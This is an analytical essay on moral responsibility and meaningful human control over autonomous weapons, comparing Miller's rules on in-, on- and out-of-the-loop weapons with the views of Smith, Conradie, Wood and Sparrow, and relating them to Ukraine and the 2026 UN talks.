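In *Autonomous Military Systems* (2023), Niël Conradie assigns responsibility to the collective that includes the weapon, and considers how to distribute the resulting burdens. Miller agrees that it is a mistake to look only at isolated individuals, and that people may bear different burdens for the same outcome. But he denies that a collective is itself morally responsible, and holds that a machine cannot participate fully in joint action. The difference matters most when no individual is at fault. If a collective can still be to blame, Conradie can hold it responsible in cases where Miller would find no one responsible, but blameless members may then have to bear burdens for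 what the collective did.

Smith instead starts from institutions, and holds that a person is responsible when an institution fairly assigns them responsibility. To work out what is fair, he borrows the political philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and asks what rules people would choose if they did not know whether they would be a company executive, a senior official or a young lieutenant. They would not want the lieutenant to carry all the blame for a weapon that others had designed and bought, but they would still hold him partly responsible, since they might be the ones relying on his judgement.

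Smith moves away from individual blame partly because it can hold people to standards they cannot meet. He imagines a drone clearing a room ahead of soldiers and classifying someone inside as a combatant in a split second. The commander cannot easily interpret its sensor data, and the drone acts too quickly for anyone to intervene. Smith would divide accountability into kinds and assign each separately. For instance, the manufacturer might have to compensate the victims, while the commander's career suffers and someone else is held criminally liable.

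Miller and Smith are both interested in designing institutions, and both look beyond the soldiers closest to the killing. But Miller thinks institutional duties ultimately rest on moral ones, whereas Smith lets fair institutions settle who is responsible. Smith's view therefore deals better with cases where everyone took reasonable care, because an institution can require compensation without finding anyone at fault. It is less clear that such compensation gives the dead what Sparrow thinks we owe them. Smith asks us to imagine ourselves only in positions within the defence system. He counts protecting civilians among the values the system must serve, but someone who might turn out to be a civilian in the room would probably want stricter rules.

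On a more demanding individualist view, responsibility must fall on particular people, and holding a certain rank is not enough to make someone responsible. They must have had suitable intentions and enough information, and must willingly accept the praise or blame as a judgement of their own character. Since no one can foresee everything an autonomous weapon might do, they would also have to accept responsibility in advance for its unforeseen actions. On this view, people may take that risk with non-lethal weapons but not with lethal ones, because they would be risking other people's lives.

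Miller agrees that responsibility belongs to individuals and that knowledge matters. He does not make responsibility depend on a person's willingness to accept it, which seems right, since a commander should not be able to escape blame by refusing responsibility. But even if a commander accepts responsibility for every death, the objection to gambling with other people's lives remains, because the people his weapon endangers have not agreed to the risk. Miller therefore also needs to explain when, if ever, using such a weapon is permissible.

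## How much human control Miller requires, and what he would prohibit

For Miller, whether an army may use an autonomous weapon depends mainly on how much control people keep over it. This requirement is usually called meaningful human control. Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, traces the phrase to Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36. In 2013 Moyes urged the British government to regulate autonomous weapons, and argued that efforts to prohibit fully autonomous ones should focus on "meaningful human control over individual attacks". He did not explain the phrase in any detail.

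In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for UN delegates, Roff and Moyes start from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. They conclude that control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and people who can be held to account.

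Miller points out that "meaningful" is ambiguous. In a narrow sense, control is meaningful if it is effective. The operator must know what the weapon is doing and be competent to use it, and its design must make this possible. In a wider sense, the person in control must also act morally, or at least be a morally responsible human being. Miller thinks armies should aim for all of this. They should not give control to psychopaths, for example.

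Distinguishing the two senses is useful. A commander who deliberately shells a village has effective control of his guns. If meaningful control required morally correct action, his crime would count as a loss of control, but that is not what makes it wrong. The weaker version of the wider sense avoids this problem because it requires only a morally responsible person.

### Human control and machine control

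Miller accepts that machines can control things too. Targeting software controls a gun if it makes the gun fire, uses data to do so, selects among several options, corrects itself using feedback, and works to some extent independently of other controllers. For example, the software might fire at an armed person only when no unarmed people are close by, and then adjust as the target tries to escape. A billiard ball that knocks another forward, by contrast, causes it to move but does not control it.

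Human control involves more than this, because a person understands what he controls, the limits of his control and its moral significance. He could choose to do otherwise, and he can respond to moral reasons as such, which Miller thinks no machine can do. Human control of weapons is also usually joint, because many people cooperate in setting the laws, missions and procedures that govern their use, so much of that control happens before anyone launches a weapon.

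By Miller's definition, a machine that controls something cannot be completely, or even almost completely, controlled by anyone else. Human control over an autonomous weapon is therefore always partial, and the difficulty is deciding how much is enough.

### Unpredictable weapons

Miller accepts that humans have less control over a weapon that learns, because it is harder to predict. But he denies that they have none, since control comes in degrees. He thinks critics should instead argue that the remaining control is too weak to be morally acceptable, and therefore not meaningful. Whether they are right depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

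Miller considers how unpredictable the weapon is. A weapon that cannot learn during a mission may be only slightly unpredictable. He also considers its firepower and range, and describes a drone with a small payload that flies a few kilometres in good conditions and strikes from very close to its target. Other factors are the quality of its sensor data and whether civilians are nearby. In an area of trench warfare, they may have left long ago.

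Finally, Miller asks what is morally at stake, a question he admits is more problematic. In April 2025 he wrote that Ukraine, which arguably faces a threat to its existence, might well be justified in using an autonomous weapon with a fairly small payload against enemy combatants. In October he mentioned Ukraine's situation only as something to take into account.

Some of these factors affect how much control people have, while others affect how much they need. Better sensors and a ban on learning during missions make a weapon easier to control. A smaller warhead mainly makes losing control less harmful. A country fighting for survival may have a better reason to accept less control over its drones, but the justice of its cause does not increase that control. Miller calls control "meaningful" only when it is morally acceptable, which makes these differences easy to miss.

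### What Miller would permit and prohibit

Miller's rules are as follows. He states several of them as assumptions and does not argue for each one separately.

- Out-of-the-loop weapons, which no one can override once they are active, should be prohibited.
- So should nuclear-armed autonomous weapons. In April Miller called it "unconscionable" to deploy one that might start a war destroying much of humankind.
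- An army should use in-the-loop weapons, which need an operator's decision to fire, wherever they can do the job.
- Where only on-the-loop weapons can do it, an army may use them under certain conditions.
- No one should use any of these weapons for law enforcement in an orderly society at peace.

Miller generally opposes using even in-the-loop weapons outside war, but he allows a possible exception in lawless areas with serious armed conflict, such as the tribal areas of Pakistan where the United States carried out drone strikes. An attack there might be justified against the senior leaders of a terrorist organisation at the height of its power, if a necessary military end could not be achieved with less harm, there was no doubt about the target and no innocent civilians were nearby.

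Miller explains what people must control by distinguishing between selecting targets before a mission and selecting them during it. American leaders chose Osama bin Laden as a target before the mission to kill or capture him, but during the mission someone still had to recognise a particular man as bin Laden. Commanders can also choose a category of targets in advance, such as all enemy combatants in a given area.

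With an in-the-loop weapon, people make both kinds of selection. Software might find a camouflaged vehicle in a large forest. An analyst then studies close-up images to check that the people in it are enemy combatants, and the operator locks the weapon onto the vehicle on the commander's instructions. The machine guides the attack from that point because it is much better than a person at hitting a vehicle that can evade or defend itself.

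With an on-the-loop weapon, people choose the category beforehand and the machine identifies individual targets during the mission. It then attacks after a short delay unless someone stops it. Miller sets four conditions for an override:

1. The operator can shut the weapon down.
2. The operator can replace machine control with human control, for instance if the weapon goes haywire.
3. The weapon performs much worse under human control than under machine control in the kind of combat it was built for.
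4. Shutting it down leaves the armed force no worse off than if the operator had never activated machine control.

Poor performance under human control explains why an army would want machine control, but it is not part of what it means to be able to override a weapon. Miller adds that a weapon that destroys enemy combatants more efficiently under machine control may also be more likely to harm civilians when many are present, so having a human take over could be worth the loss of efficiency.

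The last condition is harder to meet than it looks. If a ship's crew shuts down an automatic defence system two minutes into an attack, the enemy aircraft are two minutes closer, and the crew may have lost time it could have used to defend the ship manually.

### Three cases with a human on the loop

In Miller's first case, the analyst, commander and operator have enough time and information to judge every target and every attack, and they can stop the weapon whenever they think it is about to do something wrong. This on-the-loop weapon differs from an in-the-loop weapon only in that it fires unless someone stops it.

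It is unclear when Miller's rules would allow this. If people have time to judge each attack, they would usually have time to approve it, and he holds that an army should use an in-the-loop weapon in that case. He could reply that approving every attack might still take too long when one operator supervises many weapons. But that operator might also struggle to judge each attack well enough to know when to intervene.

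In the second case, a large squadron of manned aircraft attacks a warship, and there are no civilians in the area. The crew can stop the system before it starts firing or at any point afterwards. Miller does not think anyone has to make a separate moral judgement about each aircraft. The operator is still responsible if he fails to stop the system when he should, or stops it when he should not.

Miller calls even this case a moral dilemma. The crew cannot defend the ship without the weapon, but if they use it they might shoot down an ally's aircraft that the system has mistaken for the enemy's. This is the only on-the-loop case in the April note, where Miller concluded that deployment "seems morally justified". By October he said only that it could be justified, depending on the likely outcomes and what was at stake. In both texts he adds that commanders should plan for such situations, which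 would make the decision part of their joint responsibilities.

Miller added a much harder case in October. A single attacker, such as a kamikaze pilot, is about to drop a massively destructive bomb on a city, and only an autonomous weapon can react quickly enough to stop him. Firing is likely to seriously harm civilians nearby, so Miller thinks someone ought to make an informed judgement first. The operator can physically stop the weapon but has no time to judge whether he should. Miller also supposes that the weapon has probably identified the wrong target. But if the target is the right one and the weapon does not fire, a huge number of civilians will die.

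Miller gives no figures, but suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the pilot is carrying a bomb that would kill 10,000 people, and that shooting him down would kill 50 people on the ground whether or not he has a bomb. On average, firing would save 1,000 lives and kill about 50 people. Yet nine times out of ten, the weapon would kill an innocent pilot and 50 other people without saving anyone. Miller says that deploying the weapon could be justified, but that the correct answer, if there is one, may vary between settings.

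This weapon has an override, so it does not fit Miller's definition of the out-of-the-loop weapons he wants to ban, but it is hard to distinguish from them. An operator who cannot tell whether to use the override has no effective control over the attack, and Miller says that meaningful control presumably has to be effective. Roff and Moyes denied that pressing a "fire" button without understanding the situation amounts to control, and leaving a "stop" button unpressed without that understanding does not seem to amount to control either.

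In a longer battle, the operator might notice that the weapon was shooting at everything and switch it off. But the override is little help when there is one attacker and the weapon may need to fire only once. The remaining human control is the commanders' decision to deploy the weapon, and they could decide just as carefully whether to deploy one with no override. If their judgement is enough to justify using the weapon over the city, Miller needs another reason for banning all out-of-the-loop weapons.

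### Wood's case for setting limits in advance

Wood argues that people can keep meaningful control over a weapon they cannot override if they limit its capabilities before launching it. A weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a large building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Users can also program a weapon to switch off after an hour, to fire only if readings from several sensors agree, or to avoid anything with certain markings.

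His main example is an anti-tank weapon that detects its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when enemy tanks may be out but farmers probably are not. If it destroys a bulldozer anyway, Wood would say that the commander controlled the weapon but not the outcome. He compares this to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians may also be inside.

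Wood also objects that requiring direct control over individual attacks would rule out existing missile defences, which often have to work without human oversight. He limits his argument about out-of-the-loop weapons by assuming that armies are acting in good faith and by excluding weapons that can learn in the field. He is stricter here than Miller, who treats learning during a mission as one consideration among several.

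This is a serious challenge to Miller's ban, because Wood's limits are much like the factors that Miller uses to defend weapons that learn. If a short range, a small payload and the absence of civilians can make reduced control over a weapon that learns acceptable, it is unclear why they could never make a weapon without an override acceptable. Miller says that out-of-the-loop weapons are inconsistent with meaningful human control, but if control comes in degrees, removing one way of exercising it does not obviously remove all of it.

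Wood's argument is weaker when circumstances change after launch. Suppose the tank crews surrender ten minutes later. A weapon that targets loud, heavy vehicles will attack them anyway, so Sparrow's problem of the surrendering soldiers arises even if the machine makes no decisions of its own. This is less of a problem with a grenade, which explodes within seconds. Wood accepts that users need to take more precautions as the time and distance between launch and impact increase, but they cannot program a weapon to stop for a surrender that its sensors cannot detect. An override would allow an operator who was watching to stop the attack when advance limits would not, provided that the operator had the time and information to use it.

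Wood also doubts that a human in the loop guarantees control. He distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people hand over their judgement. An officer who carefully plans where and when to release an anti-tank weapon may have more control than an analyst who approves targets because a computer recommended them. Miller recognises this danger and wants analysts to resist relying too heavily on AI. But an analyst with only a few seconds for each target may have little choice but to rely on it. If so, Miller has much less reason to prefer in-the-loop weapons.

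### Speed, jamming and the war in Ukraine

Sparrow expects the pace of battle to push people out of these decisions. When he contacted the manager of a US Army programme to develop robotic forces, the manager insisted that a human would approve any use of lethal force. Sparrow doubted that such assurances would last, because the military reasons for building autonomous weapons are also reasons for letting them choose their targets and decide when to fire.

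Miller's rules do little to prevent this. He prefers in-the-loop weapons only where they can do the job, which depends partly on the enemy's weapons. If those become too fast for an operator to approve each response, Miller would allow an on-the-loop weapon. If they become faster still, the operator will have no time for an informed override, as in the case of the pilot over the city. An army could then comply with the ban on out-of-the-loop weapons by fitting an override switch, even though the operator would have no time to use it.

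Miller finds it "very difficult to see" why anyone would design a weapon without an override when the same weapon could have one. One possible reason is that an override on a distant weapon needs a communications link, which an enemy could jam. Sparrow warned that an enemy who successfully attacked such links could disable an entire robot force.

Ukraine is a natural test of Miller's claim. Citing a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, he describes Ukraine's armed forces as heavily reliant on semi-autonomous drones because they are short of soldiers and fighter aircraft. These shortages help explain why an army under pressure gives more tasks to machines, but they don't show that Ukraine needs weapons that no one can override.

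Suppose a Ukrainian operator locks a drone onto a tank and Russian jamming cuts the link. If the drone is programmed to abandon its attack, the jamming has stopped the strike. If it continues, no one can stop it, but a person has already chosen the target, much as in Miller's example of the vehicle in the forest. A drone that loses its link earlier and goes on to find a target by itself is much closer to what Miller wants to ban. But if that drone carries a small explosive over trenches in an area civilians left long ago, it meets the conditions in which he is most willing to accept reduced control.

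An override that sometimes fails is better than none, so jamming is a poor reason to leave it out. Jamming is a stronger reason to let a weapon continue operating once its override has stopped working. Miller could allow for this by using his distinction between a weapon's design and its use, but he would need a rule for what the weapon should do when the link fails, and neither of his 2025 texts gives one.

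### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. ThePrint reported in March that the draft text under discussion in 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this language replaced "meaningful human control" in the talks because some states had come to see that phrase as too political.

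UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted countries to agree on a legally binding instrument by the end of 2026. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) supported the draft as a basis for such an instrument but said it would need several additional elements. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, called on governments to approve negotiations on a new protocol to the convention in November.

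The UN talks on killer robots ended on 21 November with a pledge to hold further discussions and develop new rules within two years, according to a Reuters story that The News International published as *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

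Miller's rules are stricter than some proposals and looser than others. Article 36 and Human Rights Watch have called for human control over individual attacks, which seems to rule out the defences in his warship example. Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament talks, reported that one delegation earlier in 2026 wanted to prohibit both weapons that do not allow meaningful human control and weapons that are unpredictable. Miller would agree to prohibit the first kind, but he rejects a general ban on weapons that are somewhat unpredictable because they learn.

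The phrase in the draft text fits Miller's view that the amount of human control needed depends on the circumstances. But it does not explicitly require an override, so a government could argue that limits like those Wood describes are enough. US policy may be closer to Miller on this point. Wood quotes a 2023 US Defense Department directive that requires autonomous weapons to have clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate their functions.

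In his 2025 texts, Miller writes that out-of-the-loop weapons should be prohibited, but he does not say who should prohibit them or how, and he does not propose a treaty. He concentrates on how armed forces should design their own roles and procedures. This leaves Sparrow's worry about competition between countries unanswered. A treaty could help, but it would be hard to enforce if the only difference between a permitted weapon and a prohibited one were a software setting.
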